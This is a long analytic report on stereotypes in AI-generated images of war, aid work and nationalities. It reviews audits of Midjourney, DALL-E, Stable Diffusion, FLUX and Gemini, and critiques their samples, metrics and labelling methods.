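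All twenty pictures show civilians. Fire and rubble are the only signs of Hamas fighters or Israeli soldiers. The people's clothing mostly marks them as Palestinian and poor. In two of the DALL-E pictures, a mother runs with her children through devastation, lit by a ray of light that the researchers found slightly uncanny. Another shows infants asleep in neat rows. DALL-E used muted greys and browns, while DeepAI used stronger contrast. Inscriptions in two pictures identify buildings in Gaza, but most of the other scenes could be almost anywhere in the Middle East.

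Twenty pictures can show that the tools produce a motif, such as the mother in a beam of light, but they give little evidence of how often. None of the twenty shows a soldier, but even if they were a random sample, the true share of pictures with soldiers could be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate a sample of twenty would include none about one time in twenty. The sample is not random, because the students' ratings decided which pictures counted, and young journalists may well give high marks to pictures that resemble the prizewinning photographs they have studied.

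The captions could also explain some of what is missing. A news caption describes what is in a photograph, so a photograph of a family searching through rubble leads to a prompt about a family and rubble. The published analysis covers only the generated pictures, so it doesn't establish what the model adds or removes. That would require comparing each picture with the photograph that supplied its caption, to check whether the model left out soldiers who were in the photograph.

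The other audits also have small samples. Laba and colleagues report that 75 percent of Midjourney's pictures for one prompt showed combat, but that is only three pictures out of four. Kandinsky's refusal of all 41 prompts about Russian attacks is much firmer evidence, because chance can't plausibly explain it.

Palestinians have also appeared as the opposite stereotype, gunmen. In November 2023, the *Guardian* found that WhatsApp's sticker maker drew boys with guns for prompts such as "Palestinian", but children playing football or reading for "Israeli boy", according to Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023). WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it was addressing the problem. The OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023) records the case as an AI incident.

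### Doctors, volunteers and children

In the best-known test of aid pictures, from 2023, Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist then at Oxford, and two colleagues tried to reverse the "white saviour" picture by asking Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors treating poor and sick white children. *Reflections before the storm*, published in the *Lancet Global Health*, describes the results. Alenichev told the American broadcaster NPR that it was not a rigorous study. The counts come from NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public as *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023).

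Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but almost never together. In more than 350 attempts, the children were almost always Black. Only one picture showed a Black figure caring for a white child, and that child was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces. Asked for traditional African healers helping white children, Midjourney produced 152 pictures, 25 of which showed white men in beads and bright prints. Asked for HIV patients receiving care, it drew 148 Black patients and two white ones. About two thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a representative set would also be mostly Black, but less so.

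According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, the team unwittingly created hundreds of pictures of white saviours and Black suffering. The counts support "Black suffering" much better than "white saviours". Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of the roughly 350 pictures, or about 6 percent. Midjourney usually drew the doctor as Black, as requested, but drew the child as Black instead of white, so the default that persisted was the Black child as patient.

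Image models of that period were also bad at attaching two descriptions to the right two people, so they might have mixed up "Black" and "white" in any scene. Asking for white doctors treating Black children would test this. If the model was only mixing up adjectives, it would get this prompt wrong about as often as the reverse. If it almost always got it right, the fault would lie in what it had learned about doctors, children and Africa.

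The same model produced stereotypes from simple prompts. When Alenichev and colleagues entered "doctors help children in Africa", it drew white doctors among Black children and, in one case, an elephant as the doctor.

Newer versions may do better. For *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?* (2025), published by Bond, a British network of aid charities, a writer reran three of the prompts in October 2024 and reported a measurable improvement, but gave examples instead of counts. Alenichev was less encouraged. According to *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (2026), he told a panel that February that Midjourney would not draw the reversed scene from a simple prompt. He said a complex prompt eventually worked, but repeated rounds of generation drifted back towards a white doctor and Black children.

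In late 2025 the *Guardian* reported a simpler test on a much better model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, using the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Out of tens of attempts, all but two produced a white woman. Even if there were only twenty attempts, that would be 90 percent. No agency counts volunteers by race, but most people who help children in any African country surely live there.

The 2023 prompt specified everyone's race, and the model did not follow part of the instruction. This prompt left race open, so the white woman is a default depiction in the strict sense. Following instructions better would fix the first problem but not the second. The phrase "in Africa" may also steer the model towards pictures that visitors took of one another, if visitors write "Africa" in their captions more often than local volunteers do.

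Real aid photographs show a similar imbalance. *The use of imagery in global health* (Charani and colleagues, 2023) examined pictures, about 1,000 by NPR's count, in infectious disease reports from the World Bank and other organisations. It concluded that the pictures show women and children of colour in poorer countries with less dignity than people in rich ones. An image model that reproduced such pictures faithfully would reproduce this imbalance too.

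Midjourney can also write captions for pictures that users upload. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *'We can see a savage'*, had it caption photographs from "human zoos", the nineteenth- and twentieth-century exhibitions that put colonised people on display. They analysed 3,800 captions and found several kinds of colonial language, often more than one in the same caption. Captions flattened or ignored the people's culture in 54.5 percent of cases and reduced them to an ethnic type in 41.6 percent. They made the people strange or exotic in 28.4 percent, for example by calling wedding clothes a "costume", portrayed them as childlike in 26.8 percent, and described them as animals or objects in 11.1 percent.

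These percentages measure how Midjourney describes pictures, not how often it draws demeaning ones. The photographs were staged to demean, so a caption that follows their framing will be demeaning too. Ordinary photographs would probably yield milder figures. But the captions could also affect image generation, because if a developer used them to label training pictures, the next generator would learn to associate the wedding clothes with the word "costume".

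There seem to be no comparable counts for hunger. The nearest evidence is the "poor and sick" children in these tests, but being poor isn't the same as starving. It would be easy to test whether models draw a famine the way Zelizer described the photographs from Somalia, with a single unnamed child representing the whole event.

### What carries over from press photographs

Ruins are the clearest carryover from news photography to generated images. Survivors among ruins were a leading trope in the World Press Photo awards in 2010, and wrecked buildings dominate the generated images in audits of Ukraine. The passive victim also recurs, especially in the Gaza pictures, where people walk, eat, mourn and pick through debris while whoever is harming them stays out of the frame. Much of the emotion still comes from mothers and small children. The distant view of people also has a precedent in newspaper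 pictures of asylum seekers at sea.

The dead man, the most frequent trope among the 2010 prizewinners, almost never appears in the generated images. Some of the Gaza pictures show mourners, but rarely with a body.

The absence of perpetrators from generated pictures is partly inherited from photography, since Aranda's photograph from Yemen had none either. Soldiers do appear in about half of the 200 generated pictures that Laba and colleagues collected. But none of these audits reports a picture of a soldier hurting someone, like Haviv's photograph from Bijeljina of a Serb soldier about to kick a woman on the ground.

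Individuals also disappear. Readers could learn the name of the woman in Aranda's picture, and she could tell reporters what the award meant to her, but the mother in the beam of light does not exist. The only real people the audits discuss by name are Zelensky and Putin. The models usually showed Zelensky close up and Putin from a little further away, which may make Zelensky seem warmer.

Some features of the generated images have no obvious source in war photography, such as mountains behind a city on the steppe, an army occupying a city it never reached, or an undamaged Mariupol, which was in fact destroyed. These factual errors are more serious than a repeated motif, which can still be true of the event it illustrates. Midjourney also routinely drew occupied cities in sunshine, though news photographers do sometimes wait for good light.

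### Training data or safety filters

Some subjects may be missing from the pictures because the models saw few examples of them, or because safety rules block them. Theodosiou and colleagues think both are true, since humanitarian pictures of mothers and children are common in the training data and moderation discourages depicting political figures.

A filter is the obvious reason political leaders are missing, because Midjourney openly refused most requests for them. Kandinsky also openly refused requests for Russian attacks, so a filter is the obvious cause there too. A rule about political figures can't explain why the Gaza pictures show no ordinary soldiers. That could be due to a separate rule about violence or to the training captions.

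The lack of wounds in the images is harder to explain. Adobe's guidelines tell users not to create graphic violence or gore, and Midjourney's tell them to avoid shocking content, so a filter is plausible. But Stable Diffusion's terms contain no such rule, and it produced images for every prompt, yet Laba and colleagues still describe them as generic military scenes. The figures for press coverage of Ukraine also suggest that a filter isn't needed to explain the pattern, since a model trained on those newspapers would rarely draw an injured civilian anyway.

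That doesn't settle the question, because a safety decision can later look like a gap in the data, as when a developer removes gory pictures before training. Many services that run Stable Diffusion also add their own filters. Laba and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company blocks the prompt, interferes while the model draws, or discards the finished picture.

The aid pictures are the clearest evidence that the stereotypes come from the training data, or at least that they don't come from safety filters. No ordinary safety rule forbids a Black doctor beside a white child or requires a volunteer to be white. Nano Banana Pro also doesn't seem to have been cautious in late 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), of the misinformation monitor NewsGuard, asked it for pictures to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it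 produced pictures for all 30. None of this shows how it handles war prompts, but a model that refuses very little can still have a narrow default.

One could separate the two causes by asking for a wound directly in different settings. A model that draws a footballer with a bleeding head but leaves out the blood when the injured person is a civilian in Kharkiv has no general rule against blood, while a model that refuses both probably has one. Running an open model with its filter on and then off would be a cleaner test. Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked for cities, not injured people, so the absence of wounds in their pictures could mean either that the model can't draw them or that it wasn't asked to.

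Filters can also change within days, as they did at Google in August 2026. Google had added Nano Banana to Google Earth to let users alter satellite views. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* warned that someone could add a bomb crater to a war zone. Google replied that every picture carried a digital watermark, but it soon withdrew the feature to build stronger guardrails, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). An audit of war prompts run on the feature a week earlier would already have been out of date.

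Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of prompts about Sudan or Iran, or of war prompts on any model released in 2026. Newer systems follow instructions better, and some can look up a real place before drawing it, so they might show the ruins missing from earlier images of Mariupol. They may also soften violent scenes, as OpenAI's thinking mode does with risky requests. Makhortykh and Bareikytė offer their results from March 2024 as a benchmark for later models, and rerunning their 246 prompts, along with 41 that name only the city, would be a simple way to find out.

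## Large audits of how countries and nationalities are drawn

Most of the war audits had only a few pictures per prompt. Nationalities are easier to study in bulk because a researcher can reuse one prompt and change only the nationality. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion stereotyped particular groups, for example by drawing terrorists as bearded brown men. The same year, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan found that the model's default "person" was a light-skinned Western man.

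### How to count a default

Researchers write a template, such as "a photo of a [nationality] person", and generate many pictures for each nationality. A person or an image-recognition model records whether each picture shows a certain marker, such as a straw hat. The researchers also need a comparison, because a high count of straw hats for one nationality means little if the image generator puts them on everybody.

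Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeller finds a straw hat in 40 of 50 pictures of Mexicans and in 10 of 50 pictures of other people. The shares are 80 and 20 percent, so the ratio is 4. Another hundred pictures would give a somewhat different ratio, and the usual way to estimate how different is to work with its logarithm:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/40 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) ≈ 0.29

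The 95 percent range is 4·e^(−1.96 × 0.29) to 4·e^(1.96 × 0.29), or about 2.3 to 7.1. The model clearly draws the hat more often for Mexicans, but the data don't show whether it does so twice or seven times as often. With 4 hats in 5 pictures against 1 in 5, the ratio is still 4, but the range is 0.7 to 24, so there may be no difference.

A ratio can also make a rare marker look important. If 4 percent of the pictures of Mexicans had a hat and 1 percent of the others did, the ratio would again be 4, even though 96 percent of the pictures of Mexicans had no hat. Reporting both shares is safer. The range covers only random variation in sampling, so a bad template or a bad labeller can leave the true value well outside it.

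### Known stereotypes for 135 nationalities

For ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues took stereotypes from SeeGULL, a text collection covering 178 countries, and kept the ones a picture can show. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, five from each of three prompts. For Sudanese people, the prompts were "a photo of a Sudanese person", "a portrait of a Sudanese person" and "a Sudanese person".

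Three annotators examined each picture without knowing which nationality the prompt had named. They saw five attributes at a time, from a mix of that nationality's stereotypes and an equal number of random attributes that aren't stereotypes of it. They ticked whatever they could see and drew a box around the evidence. If annotators saw an attribute offered n times and ticked it k times, its likelihood is L = k/n. The score for a nationality, which the researchers call its stereotypical tendency, is

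θ = average L of its stereotypes / average L of the random attributes

The random attributes are the comparison group. An annotator who ticks attributes too readily will do so for both kinds, so the effect largely cancels out. On average, the stereotypes were three times as likely to appear as the random attributes.

| Nationality | Stereotypes ticked | Random attributes ticked | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
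| Sudanese | 38% | 1% | 27 |
| Nigerian | 8% | under 1% | 27 |
| Indian | 15% | 1% | 12 |
| Nepali | 32% | 5% | 6 |
| Mexican | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| American | 8% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Chilean | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |

Sudanese and Nigerians have the same ratio, but annotators ticked a listed stereotype nearly five times as often for Sudanese. A single tick can also change the highest ratios a great deal. Liberia's is exactly 75, which is what 75 stereotype ticks and one random-attribute tick would give, and a second random-attribute tick would have cut it to about 38. For 20 nationalities, annotators ticked no random attributes, so the ratio is infinite. These include Togo, where they ticked stereotypes 35 percent of the time, and Thailand, where they did so 1 percent of the time. The average ratio of three is more reliable than any one country's rank.

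Jha and colleagues also weighted the attributes that annotators ticked by how offensive raters had found each one. Pictures of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia had the highest offensiveness scores. Jordan had one of the five highest scores of any nationality even though annotators ticked its stereotypes only about 2 percent of the time, so its score must depend heavily on the ratings of a few words.

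In a second experiment, the researchers compared images from a default prompt ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotyped prompt ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a prompt that went against the stereotype ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They measured how similar the sets were using CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting caption get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

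For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default set was closer to the stereotyped pictures than to the non-stereotyped ones. Jha and colleagues call this the stereotypical pull. They found it more prominent in the global South (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), where all three sets looked alike. The similarity between the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets was 0.91 for Bangladeshis and 0.96 for people from Niger, compared with 0.83 for the Swiss. Adding "rich" to the prompt changed the picture of a Swiss person a good deal and the picture of a Bangladeshi very little.

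CLIP may be worse at telling apart people and clothes that were rare in its training pictures, which would raise the similarity scores for poorer countries even if the generator followed the prompt. The ranking also changes if countries are compared by how much closer their default images are to the stereotyped images than to the non-stereotyped ones. The default Canadian has a similarity of 0.94 to the stereotyped Canadian and 0.81 to the non-stereotyped one, while the figures for Bangladesh are 0.95 and 0.92. But Canada's result depends on a single attribute, because SeeGULL holds only one drawable stereotype for Canadians.

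### Comparing the pictures with the population

ViSAGe can't show whether a model exaggerates. If a third of the men in some country have beards, a model that draws a third of them with beards is accurate but could still get a high θ. *OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) therefore compares the pictures with the real population. Its toolbox, OASIS, has four parts.

The stereotype score subtracts the real share of people with a marker A from the share in the generated pictures:

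Ψ(A) = max(0, P(A in the pictures) − P*(A in reality))

Many earlier audits called a model unbiased if it split its output evenly. That rule would have a model put turbans on half of the Iranians it draws, although only about 0.2 percent of Iranians wear one. The "max" in the score gives zero to a model that draws too few turbans, because such a model is biased but isn't repeating the stereotype.

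Dehdashtian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for at least 15 possible stereotypes per nationality and, for each, a sentence describing a picture that shows the stereotype and another describing a picture that doesn't. They generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three models, then used CLIP to determine which sentence fitted each picture better. With that many pictures, the chance error is only about two percentage points. The table gives some of their results in percent.

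| Prompt and marker | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Iranian, man | 50 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Indian, man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian, tilak or bindi | 50 (assumed) | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
| Mexican, moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
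| Mexican, sombrero | 50 (assumed) | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

The newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, generally score lower for stereotyping than Stable Diffusion 2, but there are large exceptions. Stable Diffusion 3 put turbans on people in more than two thirds of its pictures of Iranians. FLUX.1 drew more Mexicans with moustaches than either of the other models. It also drew women in more than two thirds of its pictures of Indians, but its score for "man" is zero, the best possible, because the score counts only overrepresentation.

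Adding a nationality to a prompt can bring back a gender bias that a newer model had reduced. When the prompt was just "doctor", 78 percent of the doctors Stable Diffusion 3 drew were men, down from 93 percent in the previous version. Dehdashtian and colleagues guess that the developers had balanced the training data for doctors. But when the prompt named a nationality, 98 percent of the Indian doctors and all of the Iranian doctors were men. The researchers conclude that balancing data can't be the whole remedy, since nobody can collect balanced pictures for every combination of job and country.

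A model could get the shares right by drawing the same few people again and again. The second part of OASIS, the Weighted Alignment Score or WALS, measures spread. It uses a standard technique (singular value decomposition) to find the directions in which the CLIP descriptions of the pictures differ most, u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. It then takes the direction that separates "has a beard" from "has no beard" in CLIP's descriptions, δA, and checks how well the two line up:

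WALS(A) = Σ σᵢ·(δA · uᵢ) / Σ σⱼ

A high value means beards account for much of the difference between the pictures. FLUX.1 varied hats and turbans more than beards and moustaches, and Stable Diffusion 2 did the reverse. Stable Diffusion 3's pictures tended to vary the least, even where the model had reduced a stereotype.

Dehdashtian and colleagues treat a high WALS, a measure of how much images vary in a given trait, as good. This works for beards but not for every trait. Variation is greatest when about half the images show the trait, so a model that accurately drew turbans on two in every thousand Iranians would have a very low WALS for turbans.

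The third part, StOP, looks for stereotypes that nobody put on the list. The researchers sort the pictures for one nationality into clusters and pick out a cluster whose members share an obvious look. A language model then extends the phrase "This is a photo of" a piece at a time, keeping the wording s that best matches the cluster's n pictures:

s* = the s that maximises (1/n)·Σ cos(text(s), pictureᵢ)

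Here text(s) and pictureᵢ are CLIP's lists of numbers for the sentence and for each picture. For FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians, the search produced "Imam" and "Sheikh"; for Mexicans, "brero", a fragment of "sombrero"; and for Americans, "Democrat" and "border counselor". When the researchers gave some of these phrases back to FLUX.1, it drew much the same people as before, including Americans with a flag behind them. A person still chooses the cluster, and because CLIP scores how well the words match the pictures, the words may partly reflect CLIP's associations instead of the generator's.

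The last part, the stereotype propagation index or SPI, follows a marker while the picture forms. At each step t, the researchers calculate which way the model would move the half-finished picture x if the prompt described the marker (d⁺) and if it described its absence (d⁻), then compare the difference with the way it actually moves:

δ = v(x|d⁺) − v(x|d⁻)

SPI(t) = cos(v(x|prompt), δ)

A positive value means the model is adding the marker at that step. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian, age and beard formed in the first three steps and sex at about the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. The researchers also projected how the picture would finish if the model kept going in its first direction. These projections showed a man with a turban and beard, even in cases where the final picture had neither. This fits Jin, Shi and Gu's account of guidance, in which the early steps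 pull every attempt towards an exaggerated average. Later steps can still remove a marker, and the average over 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 suggests they sometimes do.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also conclude that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a small internet presence. This is plausible, because if a model's training data includes few pictures of a country, most of them may be typical ones. But they compared only three countries, India (881 million internet users), Mexico (97 million) and Iran (78 million), and three countries would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

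For FLUX.1, the order doesn't hold even for the five markers per country in the main table, where the average score is 31 for Iran, 32 for Mexico and 8 for India. Mexico's average also depends on the 50 percent share that the researchers assign to a marker when they can't find a real figure. If only 1 percent of Mexicans wear a sombrero in ordinary life, FLUX.1's sombrero score would rise from 9 to 58, and Mexico's average to 42.

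### People from 206 countries, cooking and jogging

A portrait prompt gives the model little to draw except the nationality, so it isn't surprising that the model relies on national dress. Everyday tasks are a fairer test. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro (better known as Nano Banana Pro) for a couple cooking at home, a group drinking coffee at a coffeeshop, a group jogging, a group playing soccer in a park, and one person working on a laptop at home. Each generator made one picture per task for each country, for a total of 2,060.

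Alsudais labelled the pictures by hand. A picture counted as "traditional" if at least one person wore clothing that looked traditional for the country or its wider region. Alsudais also labelled soccer and jogging pictures "impractical" if anyone wore clothes unsuited to exercise, such as a business suit.

Traditional dress appeared in 28.4 percent of all pictures, but in 70.4 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa, 65.0 percent for South Asia and 53.3 percent for countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. It was most common in pictures of cooking (45 percent) and coffee (42 percent), compared with 23 percent for soccer, 19 percent for jogging and 12 percent for working on a laptop. Some of that difference comes from the labelling, because a picture of a group is more likely than a picture of one person to include somebody in traditional dress.

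Impractical clothes appeared in 15.9 percent of the soccer and jogging pictures. This number is more telling because hardly anyone jogs in formal robes. Many people in Oman do wear traditional dress to a coffeeshop, and without a survey nobody can say whether the model shows it too often.

The newer generator did not do better across the board:

| | DALL-E 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional dress | 31.1% | 25.7% |
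| Impractical clothes for exercise | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Link between region and traditional dress (Cramér's V) | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Cramér's V ranges from 0, when region and clothing are not associated, to 1, when region determines clothing. Gemini used traditional dress less often but concentrated it more in certain regions. In its cooking images, it drew traditional dress for 19 of the 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Alsudais links this pattern to Said's Orientalism and calls it "AI Orientalism".

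DALL-E 3's prompt revision turned "a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking" into a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 88 percent of the rewritten cooking prompts but 1 percent of the rewritten laptop prompts. It sometimes described the food, so these figures overstate how often the rewritten prompts specified traditional clothing.

Alsudais then tested three programs that developers use to check whether a picture matches its prompt: CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. All three gave higher average scores to the pictures with traditional dress, though the prompts never asked for it. The gap was modest for CLIP, larger for GPT-4.1 mini and largest for ALIGN. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly higher scores to the pictures without traditional dress, while CLIP still gave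 higher scores to those with it.

A developer who used such a program to pick the best of several pictures of Omanis would therefore get more pictures of people in robes. The 28.4 percent figure doesn't depend on these programs, because a person did the counting.

With one picture per combination, the study has only ten pictures per country. If seven of the ten show traditional dress, the true share could be between about 35 and 93 percent, so the study supports conclusions about regions much better than about single countries. Alsudais reran one soccer prompt five times with each generator, and nine of the ten new pictures again showed traditional, impractical clothes. But this combination had already received both labels, so the check gives little evidence of how often a typical picture would change on a second try.

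The list of 206 countries also omits South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar, all of them at war, because OpenAI's system refused prompts that named them.

### The same clothes for every activity

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked whether the activity named in a prompt changes the picture. They combined 16 countries, three terms for people ("person", "man" and "woman") and ten activities, such as flying, playing golf and clubbing, to make 480 prompts. According to the paper's appendix, they generated two pictures per prompt, or 960 in total. The main text gives 25 per prompt, which would make 12,000.

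Ghosh and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion XL. For each country, they used CLIP to measure how similar images of, for example, "a person from Mexico" were to images of "a person from Mexico cooking", "at work" and so on. If the model changes clothes and setting to suit the activity, the similarity should be low. It averaged 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia and 0.74 for the 13 countries of the global South, where country averages ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. The groups overlapped on single activities, with Colombians on a flight scoring 0.46 and Australians cooking scoring 0.52, but all 13 countries had higher averages than the United States, Britain and Australia.

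The score measures sameness, not exoticism, so a model that drew every Colombian in the same blue jeans would also score high. The evidence of exoticism comes from the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. They describe Egyptians wearing the striped headcloth of the pharaohs while cooking, playing golf or sitting on a plane, and shirtless Papua New Guineans with painted faces buying groceries. Mexicans wore sombreros in the kitchen and on the soccer field.

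The researchers found the same thing within rich countries. When they added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans, the model drew feathered headdresses, even when the prompt asked for caps. It drew an Indigenous American parliament meeting around a fire. In images of India, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion drew a Brahmin professor in a classroom and a Dalit professor outdoors with students on the ground (Dalits are the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy). A Muslim surgeon wore a prayer cap, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. The researchers picked out these examples and gave no counts, so the examples show that the generators can draw such scenes but not how often they do.

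Ghosh and colleagues offer Kalaido, an Indian generator that accepts prompts in 17 Indian languages besides English, as a better model. Their six pictures from it show Indian men at home and hiking, and Indian women cooking, flying and playing soccer, in clothes that suit the activity. These results are encouraging, but six pictures can't show what Kalaido does by default, and the researchers calculated no similarity scores for it. They also didn't test it on other countries, so it might still stereotype other nationalities, for example by drawing Mexicans in sombreros.

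*Culture in Action* (2025) tested how newer systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Qwen-Image, depict social activities. It lists what the models overdo for each country and activity. In the images, Brazilians celebrate in swimwear, with too many flags and a favela behind them, and eat in front of a rainforest. Chinese people eat among red lanterns and oversized calligraphy scrolls, with chopsticks in every scene. Here too, the models drew the richer countries more faithfully and exaggerated them less.

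### Europe and the United States

Image models also stereotype rich and European countries. In ViSAGe, Ireland's ratio of 9.6 is higher than Bangladesh's 7.4, although annotators marked Irish stereotypes only 6 percent of the time and Bangladeshi ones 26 percent. *Synthetic Fast Food?* (Kalpokas, Oksymets and Šalaševičiūtė, 2026) audited generated pictures and text about everyday life, work, family and national character in a selection of European states. The systems mostly showed Central and Eastern Europe as rural, traditional and backward-looking. They showed Western Europe as urban, but in a romanticised and old-fashioned way.

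Fashion researcher Anna Keszeg looked more closely at the eastern half in an article for *Homogenised Heritage*, an issue of the journal Disegno on AI and Central Europe. In August 2025, Keszeg asked Midjourney for a male and a female model from each of 20 countries, once in folk costume and once in contemporary dress, 80 pictures in all. Hungarians often looked generically Slavic, although Hungarian isn't a Slavic language. Romanians looked orientalised and Czechs looked Western.

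Keszeg uses the term "paprika-effect" for the way a model exaggerates whatever makes a region recognisable. The name comes from the fashion editor Diana Vreeland, who compared the style of pre-war Hungarian dandies to the taste of paprika. Keszeg also borrows the term "noisy label" from machine learning, for a caption that people apply inconsistently. "Eastern European" has meant Slavic, post-socialist and almost Western at different times, so a model trained on such captions learns a mixture of these meanings.

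Keszeg rightly presents the work as exploratory. It has one picture for each combination, and the prompts specify the clothes, so the default can show only in the faces and styling. The result is still a different kind of problem from the sombreros, because Midjourney seems to have mixed up neighbouring countries. Hungarians would be offended by that for a different reason.

Image models have a default picture of the United States as well. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) tested FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on American states and found that a prompt for the "United States" tends to produce big cities rather than small towns and rural states. American users are better placed than most to notice this and ask for a rural state instead.

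### When two audits disagree

ViSAGe and OASIS both cover India, Mexico and Iran but rank them in opposite orders. The ViSAGe ratio is 12.1 for India, 2.2 for Mexico and 1.2 for Iran. The OASIS generator most closely related to the one in ViSAGe is Stable Diffusion 2, whose average stereotype score over the five published markers is 8 for India, 33 for Mexico and 47 for Iran. The two generators differ, but probably not by enough to reverse the order.

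Much of the disagreement must come from the stereotype lists. SeeGULL's entries for Indians include broad words such as "colorful" and "religious", which annotators can find in many portraits. The OASIS markers for Indians include the turban, which the models hardly ever drew, and India's score rises without it. The lists also vary in length. SeeGULL has 63 drawable stereotypes for Australians and 46 for Mexicans, but one each for about 30 nationalities, including Ukrainians, Omanis and Mongolians. It lists "Nepali" and "Nepal" separately, with ratios of 5.9 and 0.6. If a model drew every Mongolian in the same fur hat, the audit would miss it unless the hat were the one attribute listed.

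Labellers also introduce errors. ViSAGe's annotators identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States, and a house that looks poor to someone living there may look normal to someone in Dhaka. Hiding the nationality each picture was meant to show was a good precaution, because annotators who know that a picture is supposed to show a Bangladeshi may be quicker to see poverty.

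Software costs less than human annotators but isn't obviously fairer. Jha and colleagues tried to detect stereotypes automatically from image captions, but annotators had marked the same attributes as present only about 45 percent of the time. The captions mentioned cows and elephants for Indians even when the pictures contained none. The version of CLIP that OASIS uses identifies sex correctly in 99 percent of a large set of celebrity photographs, but beards in only 83 percent. With 83 percent accuracy and equal error rates in both directions, the 80 and 20 percent in the straw-hat example would become 70 and 30, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.3.

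Errors like that hide stereotypes. It is worse if a labeller recognises a nationality and then reports features usually associated with it, because this creates stereotypes that aren't in the picture. CLIP might well do this, given its bias towards traditional dress. The first three parts of OASIS, the exoticism scores and the "pull" in ViSAGe all rely on CLIP, so agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks.

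The comparison with reality is the hardest part to fix. OASIS has good figures for some markers, such as the share of men in a country, but no agency records how many people wear sombreros. OASIS assumes a rate of 50 percent for markers without data, which is lenient to the model. Stable Diffusion 3 put a sombrero on 17.6 percent of the Mexicans it depicted and still scored zero, the best possible score.

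One could replace the guess with a sample of photographs that weren't taken to represent the country, such as street scenes, or choose markers that can be judged without statistics. Alsudais's "impractical" label comes close to the second option, because people can tell that a jogger in a business suit is unusual without census data.

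## Which part of the system supplies the stereotype

Counting robes and sombreros in finished pictures doesn't show which part of the system put them there. Suppose someone asks DALL-E 3 for "a person doing sports in Egypt" and gets a runner in front of the pyramids. The pyramids may come from the training pictures, if most pictures captioned "Egypt" show them. Or the language model that rewrites the prompt may have added pyramids to it.

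The rewritten text for this prompt is public because Urman and colleagues collected it through OpenAI's API. It describes a runner on the banks of the Nile with pyramids in the background. The image model might have drawn pyramids even if the text hadn't mentioned them, so the text alone doesn't show which part of the system supplied the stereotype.

Comparing the rewritten prompts with the pictures doesn't settle which part supplies the stereotype either. For DALL-E 3's pictures of people exercising, Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 23.2 percent of the rewritten prompts for pictures with impractical clothes and in 4.7 percent of the others. But if the rewriter and the image model each associated Oman with robes, the same pattern would appear even if the rewritten text had no effect on the picture.

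Finding the cause requires changing one part of the system and keeping the rest fixed. If the same image model, with the same settings, generates images from hundreds of prompts before and after rewriting, any consistent difference must come from the rewriting. Developers will gain little by retraining the image model if the rewriter keeps adding stereotyped details such as pyramids.

### What the rewriting adds

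Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to audit the rewriting step. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday things, 20 for each of 14 subjects such as housing, religion and policing. Each description appears once in English without a country, as a baseline, and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Switzerland appears three times, in German, French and Italian. The full set has 8,960 prompts.

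The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Coverage of politics is uneven because refused prompts leave no rewritten text to study, and DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about mainland China and 50 percent of those about Russia, compared with under 17 percent for English-speaking places.

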